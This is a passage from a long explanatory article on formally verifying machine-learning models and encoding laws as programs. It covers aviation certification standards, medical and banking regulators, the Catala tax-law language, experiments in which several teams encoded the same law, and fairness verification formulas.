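- **D.** The same holds for such a site if it is also almost flat, with a slope under 0.1%.

Rule D follows from rule C, and Kumar included it to see whether a model that broke C would still fail where spreading was least plausible. Kumar tested boosted trees, built with XGBoost, and explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature and some terms for pairs of features. Kumar translated each model into logical constraints and checked it with the SMT solver Z3.

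| Model | Test accuracy | Rules proved | Rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, unconstrained | 82.5% | none | A, B, C, D |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | none | A, B, C, D |
| EBM, constrained on shaking | 70.5% | B | A, C, D |
| Boosted trees, constrained on three features | 69.3% | B | A, C, D |
| EBM, constrained on all four features | 67.2% | B, C, D | A |

The two most accurate models broke every rule. The unconstrained trees violate Rule C between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face, where they predict spreading with a probability of 54%. A grid of 1.6 billion test points missed this violation, but the solver found it in 0.19 seconds. An engineer might reasonably disregard an error confined to five metres beside a round-number threshold. Other violations are harder to excuse. At one site with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the same model predicted spreading with 91% confidence.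 SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among the features, ranked groundwater last of the four features there, so an engineer reading the explanation would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

The constraints in the table are a standard training option that forces the score to move in only one direction as a given feature rises. Rule B requires exactly this, and Kumar could prove it for the constrained trees by checking each of the 100 trees separately, which took 0.6 seconds instead of the 480 needed to check the whole model at once. Rule A limits the level of the score, which a constraint on direction doesn't guarantee. Suppose deep groundwater contributes −0.5 to the score, a nearby river bank +0.4 and strong shaking +0.3, and the model predicts spreading when the total is above zero. The total is +0.2, so the model predicts spreading and breaks the rule, even though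 deeper water always lowers the score as the constraint requires. Rule C covers sites that are "far away and weakly shaken", a combination that constraints on single features can't express. The fully constrained EBM still satisfied rule C, but proving this required the solver.

That model's counterexample to rule A had a probability of only 50.3%, which Kumar describes as a thin margin. But the solver returns any counterexample it finds, not necessarily the worst one, so others may have wider margins.

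The constraints reduce accuracy considerably. In a wider comparison of 33 variants, tested by sampling and only on rule B, the unconstrained models scored between 74 and 84% and the constrained ones between 67 and 71%. These figures may overstate the loss, because the test sites came from the same earthquake as the training sites, so patterns specific to Christchurch would raise a model's test score but might make it less accurate elsewhere. Full compliance also doesn't guarantee a useful model. Like the bank model that gives everyone a score of 700, a model that never predicted spreading would satisfy every rule, and it would classify 58% of the sites correctly. Kumar presents the work as a demonstration of a method, with thresholds that engineers would have to reset for other places.

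### What researchers choose to verify

Newcomb and Ochoa's broader review covers 46 studies. The largest group, with 11 studies, concerns neural networks that control something, such as a vehicle. Five studies deal with policies learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and another five with perception. None of the review's 18 categories is medicine, lending or public benefits. This is partly because the search required a phrase like "safety-critical" or "life-critical", which a paper on credit scoring might well not contain. Researchers have also worked on insulin models and on proofs of fairness.

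Robustness to small input changes recurs throughout the studies in the review, but only one, the braking-distance study, focuses on monotonicity. More recent work also often focuses on robustness. For example, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used the verifier Marabou to measure how far the inputs to a satellite fault detector could change before its output became unstable. Such results establish little about whether a model follows the rules of its domain. Newcomb and Ochoa also found that many evaluations used small benchmarks without real-world validation, and that only seven of the 46 studies explicitly discussed their limitations.

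The successful cases involve small models whose inputs are quantities with names and units, so an expert can write rules about them. They usually have few inputs, although the Airbus network has 216, which suggests that the meaning of the inputs matters more than their number. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, recommends starting with such models at Collins, using a small number of sensor values that each have a minimum and a maximum, "not images". He also observes that machine learning is often unnecessary in these cases, because a conventional program exists and the network only saves memory or time. Machine learning has the most to offer in perception, but perception models are the hardest to verify.

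*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, illustrates the difference with two Boeing networks, both checked with the verifier Venus. One network decides whether an aircraft should abandon a landing to avoid a collision, using eight inputs that give the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle. The researchers took 50 simulated situations that ended in a collision and 50 that did not, and Venus settled every query in under a second. With the largest disturbance, the decision was robust in all 50 safe situations and in 45 of the 50 dangerous ones. Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that the disturbance caused the five failures by moving the vehicles to where they would no longer collide, in which case the network was right to change its answer.

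The other network classifies photographs of obstacles and has 195,075 inputs, one for each colour value of each pixel. The researchers checked whether small changes to these values could alter the classification of 20 images. For changes of up to 0.0001, Venus proved that the classification stayed the same for all 20, taking about 42 minutes per image. For changes of up to 0.001, it proved this for six images, refuted it for two and ran out of time on the rest. For changes of up to 0.01, it proved it for none and refuted it for ten. If the values run from 0 to 1 in the usual 256 steps, each step is about 0.004, so the proofs cover only changes too small for an ordinary image file to record. Both networks were research systems that Boeing developed for a US defence programme.

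### Why "no pedestrian is missed" has no formula

Faster verifiers would not be enough to make perception verifiable. In the general form from the first section, the property would be:

for all x in D, f(x) = "pedestrian"

where D is the set of all images that show a pedestrian. The difficulty is to define D. An image is a grid of numbers, and nobody knows a formula that separates the grids showing a pedestrian from the rest. If someone did, the formula could do the network's job, and there would be no need to train one. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, consider a formal specification of this kind impossible. *CAMUS* (2019) makes the same point about images in general. Every grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense, and no one can describe which.

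*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that defining a pedestrian as a figure with a head, a torso, arms and legs replaces one concept that nobody can specify with four more. The bank's rule about debt avoids this problem because debt is an input to the model, whereas neither "pedestrian" nor "leg" is an input to a camera network.

Local robustness sidesteps the problem by relying on a person to label each photograph, so it covers only one pedestrian at a time.

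Serrano and colleagues tried to go further by verifying the camera network together with a second network that draws its images. Their task was to estimate a car's distance from a lane marking. The drawing network, G, takes the true distance d and the car's angle θ and produces a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, from which the camera network, P, has to recover the distance. The property is then about two quantities that have a meaning:

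for all d and θ in a given range, |P(G(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25

with distances in metres. They divided the range into 400 cells and had an SMT solver look for a proof or a counterexample in each. A counterexample is useful here, because it consists of a distance and an angle at which the estimate goes wrong. But a proof covers only images that G can draw, and G learned to draw from 10,000 simulated pictures of a single lane. If it never draws a worn or wet marking, no proof about P covers one. The experiment took place entirely in simulation.

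Other researchers learn the definition of D. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an Audi network that computes where a car should drive next, with an additional component trained to recognise which images a property applies to. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes separate "specification networks", which regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV might supply. The property would then require the car's network to detect a pedestrian whenever the specification network does. A verifier can work with this property because both sides are functions of the pixels. But the specification network is also a trained model and makes errors. If both networks overlook people in wheelchairs, the car's network can satisfy the property while the car fails to brake for them.

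## Do regulators require or accept such proofs?

Aviation authorities accepted formal proofs about ordinary software years before anyone asked them to approve a neural network. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes compliance with DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as the primary means of getting aircraft software approved. The standard has five levels of rigour, from A, for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety.

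At level A, developers trace every system requirement through two layers of software requirements to the source code and tests, and trace all code back to a requirement. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code without a corresponding requirement counts against the developer even if it works correctly. Developers also measure how much of the code their tests execute, a measure called structural coverage. If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code does something that no requirement specifies.

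A supplement called DO-333, also from 2011, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs, either for a few objectives or as their main evidence. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, described the aim as providing evidence "at least as good as" that from a conventional approach. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes the supplement's emphasis on sound methods.

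Developers who drop tests lose the coverage measurement that would have exposed code that no requirement calls for. They must therefore show in other ways that the program does nothing unintended and that the requirements specify an output for every input condition. According to Military Embedded Systems, Airbus and Dassault Aviation have shown that a combination of formal verification and human review can meet these extra objectives. Cofer and Miller illustrate the approach in *DO 333 case studies* by applying three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system. One of these, abstract interpretation, calculates bounds on a program's values, much as interval bound propagation does for a neural network.

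### Why training breaks the chain

Tracing code to requirements depends on people writing the program from those requirements. With a neural network, people choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets the weights. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the consequences from the point of view of three aerospace companies. Engineers cannot trace an individual weight to the requirement it serves. Structural coverage is also uninformative, because every unit takes some part in every calculation, so a single test can reach 100%.

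Zietsman attributes the break largely to non-determinism, meaning that the same input can give different outputs. Language models that generate words partly at random behave this way, but the networks in the aviation projects are fixed functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that these networks' outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. The chain breaks even for a deterministic network, because the requirements don't determine the weights.

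A formal proof could repair part of the chain by connecting a requirement directly to the function the network computes, so nobody has to explain individual weights. But a verifier must be able to check the requirement for every input, and engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't write such requirements.

Even an unbroken chain wouldn't guarantee a good specification. In Zietsman's account, a set of requirements is complete under DO-178C when every requirement leads to code and evidence and every piece of code leads back to a requirement. This is weaker than completeness as defined in the first section. A programmer could trace the model that scores every applicant 700 to all of the bank's requirements, and an auditor would find no missing links.

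Zietsman's main proposal concerns the written instructions that govern AI systems, such as an agent's system prompt. These documents can't be traced to behaviour as code can, but Zietsman argues that they could still state how to check each instruction and when the document needs revalidation. In a companion study, 37% of such documents fell below a quality threshold. Zietsman also promotes the framework behind the proposal, so the figure depends on Zietsman's own view of what a good document contains.

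### What EASA expects

EASA set out its expectations for machine learning in Issue 02 of its AI Concept Paper (March 2024), which is guidance, not law. Four of the paper's objectives directly concern the properties in the earlier sections.

| Objective | What the applicant has to show | What EASA writes there about formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stability (LM-12) | How the trained model responds to expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, across the whole operational domain | Nothing |
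| Robustness (LM-13) | How it behaves in adverse conditions such as snow or fog, outside its domain, and on inputs chosen to mislead it | "Promising", but apparently limited to local evaluations |
| Generalisation (LM-14) | That test data support the predicted limits on its error with new data | Nothing |
| Faithful implementation (IMP-06) | That converting the model into aircraft software has not harmed its properties | An example of the "specific verification methods" that EASA expects to be necessary |

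The wording on implementation comes closest to requiring proof, but it gives formal methods only as an example. Elsewhere in the paper, EASA mentions the simpler option of running both versions on the same test data and checking that the results match. For robustness, EASA also suggests using optimisation tools to search for inputs that mislead the model and then adding them to the training data. This is meant to improve the model but does not prove that no such inputs remain. The ForMuLA project concluded that formal methods could serve several of these objectives, but EASA did not recommend any particular tool as a result.

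EASA expects applicants to demonstrate stability through "verification cases", and it recommends testing to check a model against its requirements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can establish correctness across a large input space. The mathematics is right, but EASA is less strict than the argument implies.

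Verifiers have settled queries about local properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical alternative, is therefore too pessimistic about such properties when it says that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. Its warning is more reasonable for properties that must hold across a whole operational domain, which is the scope EASA sets for stability.

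EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, in which proof is optional. EASA published the first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Avionics and Testing Innovations reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

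In June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, to symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and facts) and to operations with no person present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learning system and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty.

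According to the essay, EASA uses the operational domain as a substitute for traceability. The applicant shows that an output was produced under conditions the system was designed to handle, instead of tracing the output to a rule. This guarantee is weaker because the domain determines when the model may be used but not which outputs are right.

EASA's latest summary of its approach emphasises testing. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA listed robustness testing and performance monitoring among the evidence it looks for. It suggested that authorities ask applicants how they verify generalisation and robustness, but did not mention formal methods.

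### The unfinished international standard

EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept DO-178C. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, is writing a counterpart for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, after a first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

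The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. The committee calls its approach performance-based and describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The developer sets an acceptable error rate and shows that the model stays within it, but a serious error on a particular flight is still possible.

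The limit to level C also reduces the pressure on developers to provide proofs. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* notes that the general safety standard IEC 61508 recommends formal methods for conventional software at all but the lowest level of criticality. For machine learning, by contrast, the authorities have so far kept models out of the most critical functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting no machine-learning components at level A or B. Developers who want to move into those levels will need stronger evidence, and proofs might then become harder to avoid.

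Bezzecchi and colleagues also report the FAA's concern that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as expected error and sensitivity (how much the output changes when an input is disturbed) and to show that the deployed system meets them. An applicant could use a verifier to bound sensitivity for every input in a region, but could also estimate it from samples.

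One project has already been through the FAA's process. Collins Aerospace developed a small network for a low-risk (level D) function: recommending cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore its advice. Collins described the network and its operational domain, explained the data and training, and used test results as evidence that the model met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a formal method of compliance.

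### A helicopter that estimates its own weight

Helicopters carry no sensor for their total weight, so operators rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum for the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) developed a network that estimates takeoff weight from 14 flight parameters, such as speed and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. They followed the draft ED-324 and assumed level C, so their requirements show how the draft can be applied.

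The accuracy requirements are statistical. On test data, the average error must be below 3% of the helicopter's maximum takeoff weight. There must also be at least a 99% probability that the average error across the operational domain is within 5% of the test figure, which allows it to reach 3.15%. Valot and colleagues explain that they cannot specify the right output for a particular input, because no obvious formula connects the flight parameters to the weight.

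An average can hide large errors. For a helicopter with a maximum takeoff weight of 10,000 kg, the limit on the average error is 300 kg. A network that was wrong by 200 kg on 99 flights and by 3,000 kg on the hundredth would have an average error of 228 kg and pass. The 99% probability also depends on the environment assumption that future takeoffs resemble those in the test data.

Other requirements cover every input. One of them, for numerical stability, is:

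for all x in [0, 1]³⁵⁰, |f(x + ε) − f(x)| < 0.001

Here x holds the 350 measurements, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε, which is added to each of them, is the smallest step the computer can represent on that scale. This requirement concerns rounding errors, which are far smaller than the sensor noise in EASA's stability objective, though it resembles the local robustness described in the first section. Another requirement is that no permitted input may push a calculation inside the network beyond its specified range. To meet it, Valot and colleagues replaced unbounded functions with ones that cut off at fixed values.

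The requirements that cover every input concern the arithmetic, while those on whether the weight is correct are stated as averages. The engineers had no formula for the correct weight, just as there is none for recognising a pedestrian in an image.

### Medicine, banks and the EU AI Act

Outside aviation, regulators also rely mainly on documentation, testing and monitoring. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers of AI-enabled medical devices report how well their devices perform, including for relevant groups of patients. The FDA does not require a formal proof for approval.

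The FDA has a separate arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, for models that will change after approval. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Zietsman considers this the closest any regulator has come to stating in advance when an approval stops being valid.

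Proofs could be useful in such a plan. Each retrained version needs a new proof, but the manufacturer could run the same verifier every time, which might take seconds for a small model. The manufacturer could also commit to withholding any version that failed. The plan would still need tests of medical performance, since a retrained model could keep every verified property but become worse at diagnosis.

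US bank supervisors have taken a similar approach to models in general. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, asked banks to document their models, have independent people validate them and monitor their results. It also recommended sensitivity analysis, which checks whether small changes in the inputs cause unexpectedly large changes in the output. Banks usually run this check on a sample of cases, but a verifier could cover every applicant in a stated range and also prove monotonicity. SR 11-7 left the choice of method to the bank. Such a proof would count as part of the validation, alongside whatever evidence discrimination law requires.

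The EU AI Act covers all these fields, and its high-risk uses include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. A verifier can check these requirements only after someone decides which inputs may vary, by how much, and which changes in the output are acceptable. The Act does not prescribe formal verification.

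The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in phases. As adopted, its duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. In aviation, the Act's requirements are to apply through EASA's rules instead of directly.

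Much of the practical detail will come from harmonised standards. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the parts of the Act that the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) is a draft of such a standard for quality management. It covers how a company organises its work, and a company could follow it without proving anything about a model.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its use is voluntary, and an ISO standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A lender could follow it to prove that a $50 error in recorded income never changes certain decisions, but would still have to justify the choice of $50.

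## Why is a legal rule hard to write as a complete specification?

A bank can choose how large an error in recorded income its model should tolerate, but not what tax law or discrimination law requires. Before anyone can prove that a program follows such a law, someone has to turn the law into formulas. This is easiest for taxes, pensions and family benefits, where much of the legal text describes a calculation. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) call such laws "algorithms in disguise" in *Catala*, which shares its name with the programming language they designed for these laws. A lawyer and a programmer write the code together and put each piece below the paragraph of law it translates, so others can compare the two.

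### A base rule and its exceptions

The main example in *Catala* is section 121 of the US tax code, which covers profits from selling a home. Sellers who have owned the home and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the last five years can exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their taxable income. A single seller who meets these conditions and makes a $300,000 profit excludes $250,000 and pays tax on the other $50,000.

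Couples who file a joint return have a limit of $500,000 if either spouse meets the ownership condition, both meet the use condition, and neither has claimed the exclusion for another sale in the past two years. A couple with a gain of $300,000 would then exclude all of it. If a couple doesn't meet these conditions, their limit is the sum of the limits each spouse would have had if unmarried. For example, if only one of them has lived in the home for long enough, their limit is $250,000.

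Statutes usually start with the general rule and list the exceptions afterwards, sometimes pages later. Programmers tend to do the opposite and test for the special cases first, so a translation into ordinary code is hard to compare with the text. Catala keeps the order of the statute by using default logic, a logic for rules that hold unless an exception applies. Slightly simplified, the limit in section 121 becomes:

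limit = ⟨ couple meets the joint conditions: $500,000 | always: $250,000 ⟩

The exceptions go to the left of the bar, and the base rule and its condition go to the right. The program computes the value as follows.

1. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses its value.
2. If no exception applies and the condition of the base rule holds, it uses the base value.
3. If no exception applies and that condition fails, the rule gives no value.
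4. If two or more exceptions apply, the program stops with an error.

The single seller gets $250,000 by step 2, and the couple get $500,000 by step 1. Suppose Congress added an exception that lowered the limit to $100,000 for homes on flood plains, without stating whether it overrides the limit for couples. If a couple sold such a home, both exceptions would apply, and the program would stop at step 4 instead of choosing one. Merigoux and colleagues treat this error as a sign of either a programming mistake or a fatal flaw in the law. A programmer can give one exception priority over the other, but must do so explicitly, where a lawyer can see it.

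Writing the code also brings out details that readers of the statute can easily miss. "2 years" means 730 days, because a regulation fixes a year at 365 days for this purpose. The periods of ownership and use don't have to overlap, so the program has to record them separately. Such details make the work slow, and Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to cover about 15% of section 121. Other researchers are trying to automate the coding, often with language models. *Law And Order* (2026), for example, generates the logic of tax forms and corrects it against worked cases.

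Once a rule is in this form, people can prove properties of it, as with any other function. The excluded amount is either zero or the smaller of the gain and the limit, and the limit is at most $500,000, so no seller can exclude more than their gain or more than $500,000. For longer laws, software can search for problem cases. *CUTECat* (2024) runs a Catala program on one example, records which conditions held, and uses a solver to construct another example that takes a different path through the program. *DueList* (2026) extends SMT solvers to lists, such as the children in a household, and takes several of its test problems from Catala programs.

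A proof can sometimes show that an ambiguity in a legal rule is harmless. One month after 31 January could mean the last day of February or the first of March, and many statutes don't specify which. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes a tool that tries to prove that a Catala program gives the same result whichever way it rounds such dates. If the proof succeeds, nobody needs to resolve the ambiguity for that program, but if the tool shows that rounding can change the result, someone has to choose a rounding rule.

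### Errors in official calculators

Merigoux and colleagues also translated the French rules on family benefits, which fill 27 articles of the social security code, into a program. They compared it with the government's online calculator on a set of test cases and found no differences. But the calculator had no option for a child in the care of social services, so they read its published source code for that case. There they found that the calculator's programmers had overlooked an unrelated exception. Wealthier families normally receive less, but this income rule does not apply to families with one child in France's overseas territories. The programmers corrected the code after Merigoux and colleagues reported the mistake. Merigoux and colleagues had found it without a proof, by having to work through every article and then comparing the two programs line by line.

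The French income tax was a different problem because the program already existed and few people fully understood it. Since 1990, the tax office had written its rules in its own language, M. By 2018 they came to 92,000 lines, and another 35,000 lines of code in a different language were secret. In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) set out to define exactly what an M program computes. For instance, a box left blank by a taxpayer counts as zero when the program adds it to a number, but multiplying by it makes the whole result undefined. Working out such conventions took more than a year. The researchers then built Mlang, a compiler for the tax rules. It gave the right answer on every case in the tax office's private test suite, and the office approved it as a replacement for the old system.

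*Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* encoded the income tax calculation in the SMT solver Z3 to infer general properties of the tax. An economist could use such an encoding to ask whether any household would end up with less money by earning more.

All of this work on M starts from the tax office's own program. If the office had misread a provision, Mlang would reproduce the error, and a proof in Z3 would apply to the misread version of the provision. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) finds a similar weakness in other research on legal code. Earlier researchers checked their programs against an administration's code, a calculator, other people's encodings or a single official outcome, and none used independent records of real outcomes across successive versions of a law.

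### Judgements that enter as inputs

The Catala program for section 121 takes as input the periods when the home was the seller's principal residence. Someone has to determine those periods before the calculation starts, and under US tax regulations the answer depends on all the facts and circumstances. If a person has two homes, the one they use for most of the year ordinarily counts. But the regulations also list other factors, such as where the person works, where their family lives, which address appears on their tax return and driving licence, and where they bank. The list is open-ended, and the factors have no set weights.

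Suppose a single parent spends four nights a week in a flat near work and three in a house where the children live with a grandparent. The parent uses the house's address on the tax return and sells the house for a gain of $300,000. The exclusion is $250,000 if the house was the principal residence and zero if it was not. The program computes both amounts correctly, and the proof that nobody excludes more than their gain holds either way. But the choice between the two amounts depends on an environment assumption about which home was the principal residence, which a proof about the arithmetic cannot establish.

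A programmer could replace the judgement with a points system, say three points for the most nights, two for the children and two for the tax address. The parent's house would then outscore the flat by four points to three. But this would be a new rule that neither Congress nor the tax authority has adopted, and it would produce different results from a court's in some cases.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of legal language open texture. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a child's electric toy car. Hart argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. When they banned vehicles, they were thinking of peace and quiet and had not yet considered whether to give up a little of it so that children could play with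 toy cars. On this view, a closer reading of the rule cannot show whether they meant to ban toy cars, because they had not decided.

Open texture is a problem for any complete specification. If a rule bans vehicles and defines them as anything with wheels and a motor, it settles the case of the toy car but also bans electric wheelchairs and ambulances. Even with exceptions for those two, it would still ban delivery robots, which nobody had in mind when writing the rule. The formula gives an answer in each new case, but that answer will serve the rule's purpose only by accident.

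An early attempt to turn a whole statute into a program had trouble with both exceptions and judgements. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues translated the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules. The Act makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if a parent is a citizen or is settled there, and this rule goes into logic almost word for word. The rule for abandoned newborns was harder to translate because the Act presumes that such a child qualifies unless someone shows the contrary. The program must therefore be able to withdraw its conclusion if the parents turn up, but in ordinary logic a conclusion stays proved whatever anyone learns later. Default logic, which Catala uses, was designed for this kind of reasoning, but it doesn't help with the Act's requirement that applicants for naturalisation be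 "of good character", which is a matter of judgement.

The large organisations that apply the law never widely adopted programs like this one. *Catala* attributes this to the difficulty of the translation and the social gap between lawyers and programmers. Researchers have since run several experiments to measure how much these factors matter.

### When several people encode the same rule

In the simplest of the experiments, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues gave 52 programmers the recorded speeds from an hour-long car journey and asked each to write a program that issued speeding tickets. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* recounts that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. The programmers differed over whether a continuous stretch of speeding is one offence or many, a question that hardly arises when a police officer stops a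 car. If a sensor took a reading every second and the driver was slightly too fast for ten minutes, one program could issue a single ticket and another 600.

In two experiments, people encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. In late 2020, three research assistants with legal training spent a week separately encoding the exceptions that allow people to use a work for research, criticism, parody or news. The next week, they met for two hours to agree on key terms before separately encoding the sections on what copyright covers and how people infringe it. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) reports a repeat of the exercise with eight law students in Dhaka, in two groups of four, who had learned a fixed procedure for breaking sentences into subject, predicate and object. It also compares the two results. In the table, "terms" are the basic statements, such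 as "the author was a qualified person", and "rules" are the if-then statements built from them.

| Coders | Terms: as written | Terms: after matching | Rules: as written | Rules: after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, working alone | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Australia, after agreeing on key terms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Dhaka, groups working independently | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
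| Dhaka, with monitoring by the researchers | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

The figures for code as written exaggerate the disagreement. One coder can write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two, but the programs will behave identically. Matching removes some of these differences. The researchers in Australia tidied up names and structure, and those in Dhaka paired statements that meant the same thing.

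Some of the remaining differences concerned the law itself. One Australian coder treated "research or study" as a single idea, although a court had considered the two words separately. The Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair, and one of the three coders omitted the obligation to consider them.

The high figures in the last row come from groups of students working under the researchers' supervision. When the groups worked unsupervised, on other sections, fewer than two in five of their rules matched. Agreement also doesn't show that a rule is right, because two groups trained in the same method can make the same mistake. Both experiments were small, and the coders encoded different sections in each phase, so it is hard to separate the effect of the agreed terms or the monitoring from the difficulty of the text.

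In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn an extract from US bankruptcy law into an online advice tool, then compared the tools with the law instead of with each other. Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The extract lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support and certain education debts. No court disputes that each debt has to be considered separately, yet only two of the 15 tools got this right, one from each type of team. Several teams thought that fraudsters could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. Other tools stopped asking questions as soon as a user reported owing child support, so the user never learned about possible relief from student debt.

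Under the same extract, a court can cancel education debt if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", a phrase that calls for judgement. Most US courts ask, among other things, whether the debtor could maintain a "minimal" standard of living. None of the nine teams without a lawyer recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous, and six simply asked users whether repayment would cause them undue hardship. The law students did, and five of their six teams made the test stricter so that a computer could apply it. Many replaced the minimal standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the debts of people above that line.

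Even if a verifier proved that such a tool compares every income correctly with the poverty line, the tool would still turn away people whom a court would help. The specification gap here tends to exclude people, because a sharp threshold is easier to code than a judgement and the thresholds the teams chose happened to be harsh. The participants were students with at most five hours to work, so the error rates may not apply to large software companies. But real systems have also enforced rules that the law does not contain, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme billed welfare recipients for debts they didn't owe.

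### Could lawmakers remove the ambiguity?

Supporters of formalisation reply that such disagreements are worth finding, because lawmakers can then fix the text. This is one aim of the Rules as Code movement. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, uses a definition adopted in an OECD paper to describe the movement as the drafting of rules in languages that computers can read and use. New South Wales issued a machine-readable version of its Community Gaming Regulation 2020 alongside the ordinary one to reduce ambiguity, according to *The Legislative Recipe* (2021). Jersey's legislative drafting office has a project to mark up the if-then structure of drafts. Waddington (2023), who describes the project, focuses on the logic and grammar of a provision, which drafters can still change at that stage.

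The reply is convincing for structural ambiguities. If the bankruptcy extract had been marked up to show that each type of debt stands alone, most of the 13 faulty tools might have been correct. A legislature could also declare that a continuous stretch of speeding is one offence. In Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Interview with Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner on the CATALA project*, the project's leaders say that they insert a note in the code wherever a legal text is unclear, and that they have reported inconsistencies to the authorities.

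Lawmakers may have left phrases such as "undue hardship" open on purpose. If Congress replaced the phrase with an income limit at the poverty line, programs would be easy to verify. But someone who earned one dollar more than the limit and had ruinous medical bills would get no relief, and a judge could do nothing about it. Layman Allen proposed in 1956 that lawyers use symbolic logic to remove ambiguity from legal documents. Even so, *Catala* reports that he wrote that the filling of gaps by courts "cannot and should not be entirely eliminated". Huttner, a lawyer, would use the Catala language only for laws that involve calculations, and not for the penal and civil codes.

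### What fairness verifiers prove

Laws against discrimination in lending and hiring depend heavily on judgement, but they also concern numbers, such as the share of women a bank approves. Researchers have therefore written several formulas for fairness and built verifiers for them. The most direct formula requires that changing a protected characteristic, and nothing else, never changes the decision:

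for all x and x′ in D that differ only in sex, f(x) = f(x′)

A verifier can check this with two linked copies of the model, as it does for monotonicity. Fairify, a tool from 2023, does so for neural networks with an SMT solver. The bank's model from the first section satisfies the formula automatically because its only inputs are income and debt. But it could still refuse women far more often than men if women's recorded incomes were lower. US lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule falls more heavily on one group. The formula is closer to a ban on disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group.

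To capture disparate impact, a formula has to compare rates across groups:

P(approved, given a woman) / P(approved, given a man) ≥ 0.8

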